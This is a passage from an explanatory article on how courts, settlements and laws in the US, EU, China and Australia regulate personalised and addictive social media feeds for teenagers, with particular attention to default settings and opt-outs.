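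This addresses the New Mexico judge's concern about singling out one company. It also avoids the constitutional question, because a company can agree to changes that a court might not be able to impose. The settlement gives teenagers the option of a non-personalised, chronological feed, which changes ranking more than anything the New Mexico judge ordered. Meta must also hide their like and reaction counts by default, limit night-time access and notifications, and prompt them to take breaks.

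Critics doubt that the settlement will change much. Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that it doesn't deal with infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, objected that it relies on parents while leaving default algorithms in place. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. Its recommendations aren't binding, but Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents wouldn't see the results.

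Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, wanted the obligations to be based on effectiveness, with someone other than Meta measuring the harm young people experience. A company can provide every tool in the settlement and still leave teenagers seeing the same posts. The lack of such obligations seems to me the settlement's most serious gap, and I doubt any of the parties can be trusted to fill it later.

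The settlement still has some value, because an auditor with access to internal data can find problems that outsiders would miss, and limits on night-time use don't depend on a teenager's willpower. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, thinks the settlement could become close to a national standard if the competitors join. Its obligations, however, leave the default feed ranked much as before.

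### What happens if people do nothing

Laws that give people a choice of feed differ most in which feed users get by default. California and New York passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors, meaning feeds that recommend posts based on data about the user. Platforms need a parent's consent before showing a child such a feed. New York's law takes effect only after the state's attorney general finalises the rules.

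In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked the provision that would have hidden like counts by default, because that provision regulated speech based on its content. The New Mexico judge later described like counts as among the features least connected with content and ordered Meta to hide them. Courts have not settled where to draw the line between design and speech.

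China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, give users the right to turn off personalised recommendations and delete the labels a service uses to describe them. They also ban algorithms that lead minors into addiction. But the same rules require recommendations to promote "mainstream values", so they give the government, as well as users, more influence over what people see. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. It has also proposed letting users opt out of algorithmic feeds.

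| Rule | Status | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | In force | The personalised feed stays on |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Addictive features stay on for adults |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed | Protections apply unless the user is shown to be an adult |
| California's law on addictive feeds | Mostly upheld so far | Minors don't get a personalised feed without a parent's consent |
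| Meta's settlement | Agreed | Teenagers keep the personalised feed, but like counts are hidden |
| China's algorithm rules | In force | The personalised feed stays on |

In Meta's own test, far more people left like counts hidden by default than chose to hide them, which suggests how much the default matters. The settlement's approach to like counts, which are hidden by default, is therefore stronger than its approach to the ranked feed, which teenagers have to opt out of. People may respond differently to a feed because it is a bigger part of the product, but few Twitter users opted out of its ranked feed, which gives little reason to expect that most teenagers will.

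Companies can also make an opt-out tedious to use. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning them to the personalised one. The Digital Fairness Act would help by banning deliberately complicated ways of refusing something. Domínguez de Olazábal still expects companies to treat the off switches as they treated cookie banners, which they made so irritating that people blamed the law.

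Default settings aren't a complete answer either. In Meta's test, most people turned the like counts back on, so hiding them by default may mainly annoy people. Requiring a parent's consent to change a default would keep it in place longer for children, but it would also give more control to parents, some of whom are uninterested or hostile. Chronological feeds have problems too, including more posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook in 2020.

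An opt-out is still worth having for the few people who use it, such as someone recovering from an eating disorder, who may badly want a feed that doesn't learn from what they linger on. But it changes only the feed of the person who chooses it. A girl who switches to a chronological feed can still appear in the recommendations of a man who hasn't, so the New Mexico order removes her account from his recommendations without asking either of them.
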